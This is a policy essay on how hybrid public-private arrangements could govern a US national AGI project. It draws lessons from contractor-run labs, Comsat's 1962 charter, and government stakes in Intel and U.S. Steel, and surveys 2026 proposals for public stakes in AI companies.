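# Governance Lessons from Hybrid Public-Private Technology Corporations for a National AGI Effort

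## Hybrid corporations, contractor-run laboratories and the national AI project

Hybrid public-private corporations are organisations that pursue a government's purposes with private money, private managers or both. Governments have used them for nuclear weapons, satellite communications and uranium enrichment, which seemed too important to leave to the market and too specialised or too commercial for a government department to run. Since 2024 several officials and researchers have called for or predicted an American national effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Few have said in detail who would own, run or check it. The older organisations had to settle those questions, and their records are the best available evidence on how a state-backed AI project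 might go. A project is state-backed if it aims to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and a government owns, funds, directs or holds special rights over it, whoever runs it.

### Who owns the assets and who directs the work

A chartered corporation is a company with its own statute, which sets its purpose, powers and public duties. The standard American example is Comsat, the satellite company that Congress authorised in 1962. Private investors held its shares and its own executives ran it, but Congress set its purpose by law. A government corporation also has customers and revenue, but the state owns it. One example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress set up in 1933 and which still sells electricity.

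In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the government owns the site and equipment, and a university, nonprofit or company supplies the staff and management under a long-term contract. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, has worked this way since the atomic bomb project of the Second World War.

The fourth form, the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), is a legal status that a contractor-run centre can hold, as Los Alamos does. The Congressional Research Service describes the terms in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021). Unlike an ordinary contractor, the centre gets access to government and supplier data, including some that is sensitive or proprietary, and to government employees, equipment and property. In return it must act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of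 interest and disclose its activities fully to the agency that sponsors it. It may not use its privileged position to compete with private firms for federal research contracts, though this ban does not cover its parent organisation. Contracts run for up to five years, but the agency can renew them after a review, and in 2021 the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was still working under a contract from 1964.

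Twelve federal agencies sponsored 42 such centres in 2021, of which 27 were research laboratories and the rest were centres for policy analysis or systems engineering. Together they received $15.4 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about a tenth of federal research spending. The government used contractors, and still does, largely for staffing reasons. As the Congressional Research Service explains, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor's staff, and in the 1940s, as now, people doubted that the civil service could recruit and keep enough scientists.

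The table places these forms on two scales, with an ordinary agency laboratory at one end and an ordinary supplier at the other.

| Form | Who owns the assets | Who directs daily work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency laboratory | Government | Officials | Naval Research Laboratory |
| Government corporation | Government | The corporation's managers, under a board that the state appoints | Tennessee Valley Authority |
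| Contractor-operated laboratory | Government | Contractor | Los Alamos |
| FFRDC | Usually the government | Contractor, with privileged access and limits on competing | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory |
| Chartered corporation | Usually private shareholders | The company's executives, within the charter | Comsat |
| Ordinary supplier | Private shareholders | The company's executives, within the terms of a sale | Boeing |

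Ownership determines what the government keeps if it breaks with the operator. The government can dismiss the contractor at Los Alamos and keep the laboratory, but it could not have dismissed Comsat's managers and kept the satellites, which belonged to the company. Whoever directs the daily work learns of trouble first, and that is nearly always the operator.

### The principal-agent problem

All of these forms share what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who knows more about the work and has other aims besides the principal's. Here the state is the principal and the operator is the agent. The operator shares the state's goal to some extent, but also wants a fee, a good reputation, interesting research and little scrutiny.

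Suppose a company runs a government plutonium plant and its engineers notice a worn valve. If the company stops the plant to replace the valve, it will miss a delivery date and lose $10 million of its fee. If it keeps the plant running, there is a 5% chance of a leak that would do $500 million of damage, an expected loss of $25 million. Provided that the delay itself costs the government little, the government would much prefer the repair. But it has granted the company an indemnity, a promise to cover its liability for this kind of harm. The company's expected loss from a leak is therefore close to zero, so it keeps the plant running. It would choose the repair only if it bore more than 40% of the damage, because 40% of the $25 million expected loss equals the $10 million fee loss. Few companies could pay $200 million for one accident, and many would refuse to run the plant on those terms,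 which is why the government offered the indemnity.

The government could order the repair if it knew about the valve, but to find out, it needs inspectors who understand valves and can get into the building. Federal procurement rules similarly require an agency to have the expertise to review an FFRDC's performance before establishing one. The state can also tie the operator's fee to safety as well as output, though the operator will then attend to whatever the fee formula measures. Or it can pick an operator whose aims are closer to its own, which is one argument for universities over companies.

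Each of these remedies depends on officials wanting to hear bad news, and they may not. A department that has promised Congress a delivery date has its own reasons to leave a safety fault unfixed, so its interests can conflict with those of Congress just as the operator's can conflict with the department's. This is the case for an independent body that checks safety and answers neither to the operator nor to the officials responsible for output.

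Governments have had to balance four aims in these arrangements: control over a technology that bears on national security, commercial incentives that attract private capital and skilled people, safety, and often foreign partnership. They seek foreign partners for money, sites or legitimacy, or to keep them from building a rival. These aims conflict in fairly predictable ways. An operator that must clear every decision with officials loses the speed and freedom that justified hiring it. The secrecy used to keep out spies also shuts out allies and safety inspectors.

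### What a "national AGI effort" has meant

The most prominent official call for a national AGI project came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the national security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. The report defined AGI as systems that match or beat human abilities in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a more demanding definition than most people use.

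The recommendation came with two specific measures. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels in a system that requires suppliers to fill rated defence orders ahead of other work. Both are procurement tools and would leave the companies' corporate status unchanged. The recommendation did not settle who would own the resulting models, direct the research or inspect it. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong's Reuters report from the day of release, noted that the commissioners had stressed public-private partnership without giving any specific investment strategy. One of them, Jacob Helberg, suggested to Tong that faster permits for data centres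 might be an example of how such a partnership could help.

The Manhattan Project is a less definite model than its name implies, because it was a government programme but contractors ran much of it, including Los Alamos. Some scholars would drop the comparison altogether. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* published earlier in 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He insisted that this claim was mainly descriptive. Part of his reasoning was that no private company could keep a trained model's weights from Chinese intelligence once stealing them became a top priority in Beijing. Weights are the numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. He also thought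 it absurd for a chief executive to hold personal command over something with the military value of a nuclear arsenal. And he expected commercial rivalry to push companies through the most dangerous period without stopping, whereas a government might "spend some of our lead" on safety. But he wrote that he was not confident a government project would be competent either.

Aschenbrenner thought literal nationalisation was possible but unnecessary. He pictured something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government. The companies would agree "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) to merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a coalition of democracies would form around the project. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He left the details as "a story for another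 day", which is a large omission because they determine whether the operator has any reason to report problems.

He expected the project to start between late 2026 and some point in 2028, so as of December 2026 the forecast has neither failed nor come true. He also would not take a slow start as evidence against it. He pointed out that Einstein's 1939 letter led to a committee and about $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's research, and that the full-scale bomb effort began only in December 1941.

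*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a "US National Project" with three other scenarios, including a "Light-Touch" world much like the present one. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants countries to jointly build the means to halt frontier AI, and they would prefer a halt to either scenario. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high under the light touch, because a single project can impose safeguards and keep dangerous models from spreading. They rate the risks of war and of a bad regime entrenching itself as high under a national project and medium under the light touch, and the risk of losing control of the AI as high under both. These ratings are their own judgments, and a reader less worried about misaligned AI would score the scenarios differently. If they are roughly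 right, centralising the work does little by itself to solve the control problem, and the outcome depends on what happens inside the project. Their research questions include what lessons to draw from existing public-private partnerships in national security technology.

The proposals follow three main routes, which can overlap:

- **Nationalisation.** The state takes the companies over. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, makes the case from the left, on the ground that a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. A government can also take a smaller stake and leave the company in private hands.
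- **Partnership.** The companies stay private and the state supplies money, infrastructure, orders or protection. Pham (2026), in *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in a student journal, has one of the more detailed designs: a federally chartered National AGI Consortium, with a private-sector majority on its board, matched funding that the government would release by milestones, independent audits and a five-year limit unless Congress renews it.
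- **Coalition.** Several democracies pool money, chips and researchers, usually with the United States in the lead.

Pham takes much of his design from Sematech, a consortium of fourteen American chip makers that, starting in the late 1980s, matched about $100 million a year from the Defense Department. Sematech's rules barred it from selling chips, and Pham would likewise bar the AGI consortium from developing its own AGI products. That removes a conflict of interest, but it also means the consortium would not build AGI, only arrange power, computing and shared safety research for the companies that do. He credits Sematech with the American chip industry's recovery in the early 1990s, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the 1986 trade agreement with Japan and Japan's own slump.

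### Where the United States stands in December 2026

The federal government has taken none of these routes. Private companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build and own the leading models. In *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, Curi (2026) reported in October that a voluntary review process within the Commerce Department had covered top models from all three. A White House task force has 120 days to recommend a policy, and its members disagree about how much oversight they want. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, told Curi that fixed legislation would risk becoming outdated immediately. He and other officials trust third-party audits and direct reports to company boards, because securities law gives those some force. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president welcomed a September accord with the industry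 as a sign that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

That executive order makes the official documents confusing. In it, President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, but federal press releases now use it for any AI system, including those in the programme that people most often mistake for an AGI project.

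That programme is the Genesis Mission, which the president ordered on 24 November 2025. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as the country's flagship effort in AI for science, with 15 federal agencies taking part. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Pham notes that the order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition.

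The organisation is much looser than that comparison suggests. In December 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) listed the first partners, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They had signed memorandums of understanding, which are normally statements of intent with few binding obligations. Two months later, the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) announced a membership body to match partners, run working groups and handle agreements. It is administered by TechWerx, an outside intermediary operated by the research institute RTI International. By 22 July 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) reported, the members were all 17 of its national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies,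 nonprofits and philanthropies. Partners had committed more than $800 million, some of it in cash and the rest in computing credits, cloud services, expertise and access to AI models, though companies that offer access keep the models themselves.

The Genesis Mission's projects are scientific. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, put the whole programme at $5 billion and reported that Los Alamos and Sandia, both contractor-operated, would lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced twelve more awards worth $159 million in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The funded work included a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and software to run particle accelerators. Together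 with six smaller awards, these brought the first year's total to 297 projects. For comparison, Pham cites a projection by OpenAI that it would spend $115 billion between 2024 and 2029.

The Genesis Mission connects AI companies with contractor-run laboratories, but it gives the government no ownership of frontier models and no say in how the companies train them. Even at this scale, its funding is disputed. When Zhang (2026) asked about the rest of the department's science budget in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

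## Comsat: a private company under a public charter

Congress went much further with communications satellites than the Genesis Mission does with AI. Besides setting Comsat's purpose, the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* reserved three board seats for presidential appointees and gave several agencies power over the company's decisions. The government bought no shares, so Comsat's record gives some idea of how much control a state can have over a company without owning any of it.

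### Why neither AT&T nor the government got the satellites

AT&T was the obvious company to build a satellite system. It dominated the American telephone network, had a near-monopoly of overseas calls and had designed Telstar, an experimental satellite that NASA launched in July 1962. But whoever built the system would also get a monopoly, at least at first. Levin, an economist writing in Comsat's early days, noted in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (1965) that one satellite over the Atlantic could provide as much capacity as all the world's intercontinental circuits did in 1962. In early forecasts, a global system would not cover its costs before 1970.

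*An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT*, a master's thesis (Shifflet, 1985), describes three bills that Congress considered. One would have given the satellite system to the carriers, the regulated companies that carried the public's calls and telegrams. Senators Kefauver and Morse championed another that would have made it government property, arguing that taxpayers had already paid for the research. President Kennedy's bill let carriers and the public share ownership. Supporters of government ownership filibustered in the Senate and lost, and Kennedy's bill passed with minor changes.

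Nobody formally proposed giving AT&T the whole system. Levin explains that opponents of government ownership were afraid to propose it because a single-company monopoly was easy to attack. Critics doubted that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, could hold down AT&T's rates or make it buy equipment fairly. Some also disliked having one giant firm represent the country abroad.

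Levin thought the case against government ownership was weaker. Opponents of government ownership feared that the state would take over other communications next, that it lacked the engineers, and that it would scare off private capital. They also wanted the carriers, not the taxpayer, to bear the early losses. Levin replied that governments commonly provide the roads on which private trucks run, and that a public owner would not have the carriers' conflicts of interest. He thought Congress had relied on factual assumptions that remained in dispute to the end, such as the claim that only private ownership could deliver a system quickly.

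Edward C. Welsh, executive secretary of the National Aeronautics and Space Council, recalled in an interview with Comsat History that Kennedy had asked the council to take charge of the policy in June 1961. Its members included the secretaries of State and Defense. According to Levin, the Defense Department saw the satellites as a potential military resource. The department accounted for 22% of the revenue from telephone calls between the United States and other countries in 1961, but it sent about four-fifths of its overseas traffic over its own network. Congress left the department free to build separate satellites for "unique governmental needs", and by 1964 the department was planning to do so.

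The State Department hoped that satellites would speed up the growth of poor countries and even prevent wars caused by misinformation or accident. The Justice Department's main concern seems to have been competition, although the evidence is mostly scattered testimony. *The Communications Satellite Corporation* (Schrader, 1965) credits the compromise to Nicholas Katzenbach, then an assistant attorney general. Levin cites Katzenbach's testimony among proposals to protect the new company's right to own ground stations, a right AT&T wanted to reserve for the carriers.

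### The controls in the statute

The Act describes Comsat as a corporation for profit that "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government", though this wording does not settle every constitutional question about its status. Comsat's statutory purposes were to set up a global system as quickly as practicable, include poorer countries, give all authorised users equal access and maintain competition among suppliers. Kennedy appointed the incorporators, who served as the first board, and he had to approve the articles of incorporation. Schrader points out that the Act did not give the President power to approve later amendments.

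Congress reserved half of each issue of Comsat shares for carriers that the FCC had approved, and barred the carriers from together owning more than half of the voting stock. No other shareholder could own more than 10%. The FCC could force one carrier to sell shares to another at a fair price.

The board had 15 directors, all American citizens. The carriers elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, which reduced the number of seats AT&T could be sure of filling from four to three. AT&T ended up with 29% of the company, or 58% of the carriers' half. The Act required cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder concentrate its votes on a few candidates, and under that system 58% is just enough to guarantee four of six seats. Under ordinary voting without the limit, AT&T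 could have filled all six.

The other controls came from outside the company:

| Who | Powers under the Act | Could they stop Comsat from acting? |
|---|---|---|
| FCC | Set rates, license ground stations, approve the technical design, approve borrowing and later share issues, police purchasing | Yes |
| President | Supervise dealings with foreign governments, review the whole programme, coordinate the agencies | Abroad, yes, though the Act did not say how |
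| State Department | Receive notice of foreign negotiations and give advice; ask for service to a particular country | No |
| NASA | Advise on design; sell launches at cost | Hardly, once the FCC had approved the system |
| Attorney General | Ask a federal court to stop conduct contrary to the Act's purposes | Yes, if the court agreed |
| Congress | Amend or repeal the Act at any time | Yes |

Levin expected these overlapping powers to cause trouble. For example, NASA might have to launch a system it had advised against, because the Act obliged it to serve whatever the FCC approved. He also doubted that the FCC would ever withdraw its approval once a company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, since the FCC had never revoked a carrier's licence to force the carrier to adopt better technology.

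The FCC used its control over Comsat's finances almost at once. Schrader reports that in July 1963 the commission approved a $600,000 loan but restricted $500,000 of it to research and design. That summer it also criticised the board for not yet offering shares to the public. Comsat complained that the regulator was doing the directors' job. Schrader concluded that no other nominally private company faced such government control, and doubted whether Comsat was really private.

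### What three directors out of fifteen could do

With all 15 directors present and ordinary majority voting, a decision needed eight votes. The three presidential directors could not block one alone. Even if a decision had required a two-thirds majority, they would have needed three allies to stop it. They had influence only when the other two groups disagreed. If all six carrier directors opposed all six public directors, whichever side won over two of the appointees would prevail. If two public directors joined the carriers, that side had eight votes and did not need the appointees.

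As board members, the appointees could learn about plans, budgets and contracts before outsiders did, and could ask awkward questions. But the Act gave them no veto, no power to delay a decision and no duty to tell the President or the FCC what they had learned. It required annual reports from the company, the President and the FCC, but not from these directors.

It was unclear whether the directors appointed by the President could put the government's interests first. The Attorney General advised in 1962 that they held private offices, even though the Senate had confirmed them. Schrader also found some indication in the Senate debate that the directors were to be fiduciaries of the corporation, owing their loyalty to it. If an appointee had learned that Comsat planned to delay service to a poor country because the service would lose money, he could have argued as a fiduciary that the plan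 was contrary to the company's statutory purposes. He would have had much less freedom to take the board papers to the State Department.

Levin asked whether the FCC would give special scrutiny to decisions that the government's directors had opposed. This would have let the directors alert the FCC even when they were outvoted, but the Act did not provide for it. He also reported worries that the appointments would make Washington answerable for the company's conduct overseas and suggest to small investors that the government had endorsed the shares.

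The first three appointees were the union leader George Meany, the General Motors chairman Frederic Donner and the university president Clark Kerr. All three had demanding jobs elsewhere, and none was a government official. Kennedy's earlier choice of incorporators may have mattered as much. At least four of the six directors whom the public shareholders elected in 1964 had been incorporators, so presidents had originally picked at least seven of the 15 directors. This was an accident of the start-up period, and nothing in the Act preserved it.

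Congress amended the Act in March 1969 with *Public Law 91-3* (1969). The carriers would now lose board seats to the public shareholders as they sold shares, on a sliding scale from six seats to none, while the President still appointed three directors. This weakened the President's appointees, because once the carriers held less than 40% of the shares, the public shareholders elected at least eight directors, enough to win any ordinary vote on their own. By the end of 1972 the carriers held about 30%, which gave them three seats and the public shareholders nine.

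### The share sale and Early Bird

Comsat quickly did what Congress had created it to do. Its shares went on sale on 2 June 1964, and *COMSAT at 10*, the company's anniversary history, records that buyers asked for more shares than were on offer that day. Comsat sold 10 million shares at $20 and kept about $196 million after costs. Half the shares went to 163 carriers and half to more than 130,000 individuals, who were limited to 50 shares each and got 10 to 15 on average. The carriers had also asked for more than their half, and the board used an FCC formula to cut AT&T's allotment below what it wanted.

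The first satellite, Early Bird, went up on 6 April 1965 and began commercial service that June. It raised telephone capacity across the Atlantic by nearly two-thirds. By July 1969 the system covered the globe. Comsat made its first operating profit at the end of 1967, although its officials had told investors to expect one around 1970 or 1971.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the charter. NASA had developed much of the technology with public money and sold the launches. AT&T would probably have built something just as fast, and Levin thought that either AT&T or the government could have acted alone. Private ownership did not get in the way, and the share sale showed that small investors would put money into a heavily regulated company with no profits in sight, though they had a congressional mandate and a legal monopoly to reassure them.

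### Owners who were also customers and rivals

The carriers' position was awkward from the start. They owned half of Comsat and made up nearly all of its customers. They also owned undersea cables that competed with it, and several had subsidiaries that made satellite equipment.

AT&T could gain by using its own cable even when that hurt Comsat. Suppose it could send a batch of calls by satellite or by cable, and choosing the cable would cost Comsat $1 million in profit. As a 29% shareholder, AT&T would bear $290,000 of that loss but keep all of any gain from filling the cable. The Act slightly strengthened this incentive by barring carriers from counting their Comsat voting shares in the rate base, the investment on which a regulator lets a utility earn a return. Levin added that diverting calls would encourage further diversion. With fewer calls to share the satellite's fixed costs, Comsat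 would have to charge more per circuit, which would make the cable look even cheaper.

Limits on votes do not solve this problem, because AT&T could have withheld traffic from Comsat even without any board seats. Levin doubted that anything short of a second satellite system would solve it, since the companies' relative power outside the venture "might simply be reproduced in the bargains struck inside".

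Levin also feared that the carriers would hold back better technology to protect what they had already built. AT&T had committed itself to cables and to large numbers of low satellites that moved across the sky, and he worried that Comsat would stick with a low system even after high satellites, which stay above one spot on the equator, became practical. But Early Bird was a high satellite, and Hughes Aircraft, which was not a carrier, built it. Hughes also won the contracts for the second and fourth generations. The board's structure may have helped, since the carriers had only six of the 15 votes. But high satellites also worked better than most people had expected in 1962, and AT&T itself had said in 1963 that it would meet its future Atlantic needs by satellite.

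The disputes between Comsat and its owners went to the FCC. In May 1965 the commission gave Comsat sole responsibility for the first three American ground stations. In December 1966 it cut Comsat's share to half and divided the rest among the carriers. The Act did not require Comsat's board to settle such questions, and its six carrier directors and six public directors could hardly have done so among themselves.

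By the end of 1972 most of the carriers had sold their shares. About 60 still held some, but AT&T's 2.9 million shares made up nearly all of their combined 30% stake. The sliding scale now gave the carriers three board seats, and AT&T had enough votes to fill them all. In 1964, the limit on its votes had also held it to three seats.

### Rates and scope

Rate regulation was the FCC's strongest routine power, but it was very slow. Comsat filed its first rates in May 1965, at $4,200 a month for its half of a telephone circuit to Europe. Hearings on whether those rates were reasonable opened in March 1972. An appeals court reviewed the result in an opinion by MacKinnon (1977).

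The argument was over Comsat's rate base and its allowed rate of return, which are multiplied to give a regulated utility's permitted profit. The FCC cut both. It excluded about half of the rate base Comsat proposed, including a $25 million reserve against launch failures. Comsat had no debt and wanted a return of at least 15% on shareholders' money. The FCC allowed 11.3% and treated the company as if it had borrowed 45% of its capital at 10.2%, as most utilities would have. The weighted average came to 10.8% (0.45 × 10.2 plus 0.55 × 11.3). On every $100 million in the rate base, Comsat could earn $10.8 million a year instead of $15 million, plus up to another $1 million if it found savings.

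The court upheld the FCC's general method and its rate of return, but sent back two smaller items, the interest charged on construction funds and the treatment of laboratories. So the regulator could decide how profitable Comsat would be, but a largely final answer took 12 years. Comsat had cut its rates twice in the meantime, and it is unclear how much the threat of a ruling influenced those cuts.

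The company's scope was harder to police. Comsat first asked in August 1966 to serve customers inside the United States. The FCC allowed this only through a separate subsidiary. If it worked for AT&T, it also had to lease capacity to other carriers on the same terms. Shifflet writes that in 1979 the FCC began to worry that outside ventures were distracting Comsat from its work for Intelsat, the international consortium through which it owned the satellites jointly with foreign partners. A year later the FCC proposed splitting Comsat in two, and a 1983 House bill would have done the same.

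Shifflet blames the Act's loose wording. For instance, the Act let Comsat do research "related to its mission", which could justify almost any project. He also argues that Comsat looked for new business because it lost its majority in Intelsat and its job as manager there. The dates only partly support this, because the reduced role took effect in 1973, seven years after the first domestic proposal. A simpler explanation is that a company with shareholders looks for ways to grow. According to the FCC's (1998) summary, its *COMSAT* order later freed the company from the stricter rules for dominant carriers in markets that produced about 85% of its Intelsat revenue.

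### Who could give Comsat instructions

Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat, where its votes could commit the country to new satellites. The Act let the President supervise Comsat's foreign relations and the FCC regulate its facilities, so both had authority over a decision to build a satellite with foreign partners. In *Greater Coordination and a More Effective Policy Needed for International Telecommunications Facilities*, Staats (1978), the head of Congress's audit office, reported that the FCC and the State Department had disagreed over which of them could instruct Comsat. They agreed on a procedure for sending instructions without deciding who had the final say or which subjects the instructions would cover.

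This caused practical problems. Before ruling on Comsat's application to build a proposed satellite, the FCC told the company that it did not object to the plan, and may have given up its chance to refuse. On another occasion, the FCC endorsed a new satellite facility more than a year after Intelsat had approved it. Staats recommended that the FCC have the final say on regulatory matters and the President on foreign policy. Under his proposal, the President could also override the FCC where he found a clear national interest, and nobody would tell Comsat to join in building a facility before the FCC had licensed it.

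None of those recommendations to Congress relied on the three presidential directors. The FCC's own study of Comsat two years later didn't rely on them either, and recommended a government representative on the company's delegations to Intelsat. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner James H. Quello*, Quello (1980) thought this unnecessary. He wrote that Comsat had served the country well for 18 years and that including an official might change its relations with foreign partners. But the FCC's request for a representative suggests that it did not see the board seats as a way to bring public policy into the company's decisions.

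The traceable government interventions came through licences, rates, approval of finance and instructions about Intelsat. The record is too thin to show whether the appointed directors also restrained the company, because companies seldom publish board votes and a director who talks colleagues out of a bad plan leaves little trace. Their votes, at least, cannot have been much of a restraint after the early 1970s, when the public shareholders' directors had a majority of their own.

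## Government shareholdings, golden shares and legal status

The government never owned a share of Comsat, so its control had to come from the statute. According to the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, the Trump administration has taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies. In 2026 politicians and AI executives began to discuss government stakes in the companies that build frontier AI. The effect of a stake would depend on the rights attached to it, and the administration's deals with Intel and U.S. Steel gave it almost opposite sets of rights.

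### What each kind of holding gives the state

A passive stake gives the state only a financial return, from any dividends the company pays and any rise in the share price. Voting shares add some influence, because shareholders elect directors and approve mergers. But shareholders rarely vote on products, so a state with 10% of an AI company would normally have no vote on whether to release a new model.

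A state that can appoint most of a company's directors can direct the company, since the board hires and fires the chief executive. But corporate law normally requires directors to serve the company and its shareholders as a whole. This duty probably applied to the three directors the President appointed to Comsat's board.

A golden share lets a government veto named decisions without owning most of the company. Britain issued many of them when it sold off state companies in the 1980s. It still holds one in Rolls-Royce, which makes the reactors for British submarines, and can use it to block a sale of that business. A golden share costs almost nothing, but it only lets the government block the decisions listed in its terms. A government could use one to stop a factory from closing, but not to order a new one.

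### Intel and U.S. Steel

The US government's stake in Intel began as grants it had promised the company for chip factories and for a programme of secure chips for the military. In August 2025, with $8.9 billion still unpaid, the Commerce Department agreed to pay it in return for shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a notice to the securities regulator, sets out the terms.

The U.S. Steel share was a condition of the company's takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel. In June 2025 President Trump allowed the purchase if both companies signed a national security agreement. That agreement is not public, but the law firm Weil lists the main rights from a U.S. Steel press release, and Holland and Alper of Reuters give further details from the commerce secretary.

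| | Intel | U.S. Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | 9.9% of the shares | None |
| Board | No seat | One independent director |
| Votes | Must follow the board's recommendations, with exceptions | Consent rights on listed decisions |
| Vetoes | None | Cutting or delaying $14 billion of promised investment, moving jobs or production abroad, closing plants early, and other matters |
| Resale | None for a year, then only through broad public offerings | Forbidden |
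| Holder | Commerce Department | President Trump, or someone he designates |

Intel announced that the government would have no governance or information rights beyond those that come with its shares. The Commerce Department may vote as it likes only on proposals that would break the agreement, stop Intel from carrying it out or damage the company's relationship with the government. On all other proposals it must vote with the board, which strengthens Intel's management. If a holder of 9.9% always sides with the board, opponents need more than 55% of the remaining votes to win, instead of just over half.

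One term does affect Intel's strategy, by discouraging a sale of the factories without forbidding it. The government received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other firms, falls below 51%. If the shares were then trading at $30, the government would gain about $2.4 billion at the other shareholders' expense.

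The U.S. Steel share has no financial value, and Cravath, another law firm, cites media reports that its holder cannot sell or transfer it. The share is unusual because of who holds it. According to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*, the company's charter names Trump and requires written consent from him or his representative while he is president. PublicSource, citing the company's filings, reported that the powers pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments under any other president. In a letter that November, Trump (2025) wrote that he held the share, and he designated an under secretary of commerce in connection with monitoring the company.

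In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that U.S. Steel had dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the commerce secretary warned that Trump would use the golden share to veto it. But none of the powers that officials have described covers plant safety. When an explosion at the company's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two workers in August 2025, the usual federal safety agencies investigated.

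### The 2026 proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders started the public debate in early June 2026 with an op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. That week Trump told reporters that there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been promoting the idea to the administration for a year, and that people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a July *Financial Times* report that Altman had suggested that each leading AI company give the government a 5% stake.

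*Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that, in an interview published on 1 October, Trump said he would not nationalise the leading laboratories but answered "I might" when asked about taking shares in them. Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a stake in the company. By early December, no agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic had become public.

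Sanders's bill is much more detailed. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on 18 June, would require any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI or advanced robotics to pay a tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to the government, leaving the old owners with half. It would also have to give the government a new share for every share it issued later, including shares for employees. A company that underpaid would owe extra shares, calculated as if the rate were 60%.

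A public fund would hold the shares, and a seven-member commission would vote them. Sanders's office estimated the fund's value at $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Congress could spend 5% of that each year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 per American. Sanders said the money would come from shareholder dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for it to receive $350 billion. By comparison, Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue in May at about $47 billion. Even though the bill would also cover profitable chip makers such as Nvidia, the early payments would probably be well below $1,000 per person.

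Supporters make two arguments. The first is that it is fair for the public to share AI companies' profits, because the companies trained their models on books, art and conversations that the public produced. The second is that shares would give the public power that a tax on profits would not. Sanders wants the public to be able to "stand up and say no" to harmful developments. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public shareholding more generally, arguing that critics of the recent deals overlook their civic benefits.

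Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) calls the bill a seizure of property, and argues that directors who vote against a company's financial interests will shrink the fund meant to pay everyone. American Action Forum expects favouritism, with suppliers courting the White House and companies using government directors to obtain contracts or keep out competitors. Fortune argues that buying shares in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year amounts to a bailout. That objection applies less to Sanders's tax, since his fund would pay nothing for its shares.

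A smaller stake would avoid much of the fight over property, but it would give the public less money and almost no power. Sanders's proposal for a 50% stake has little chance of passing the current Congress. If it did pass, the courts would have to decide whether it was a tax or a taking of property that requires compensation.

### A say over safety

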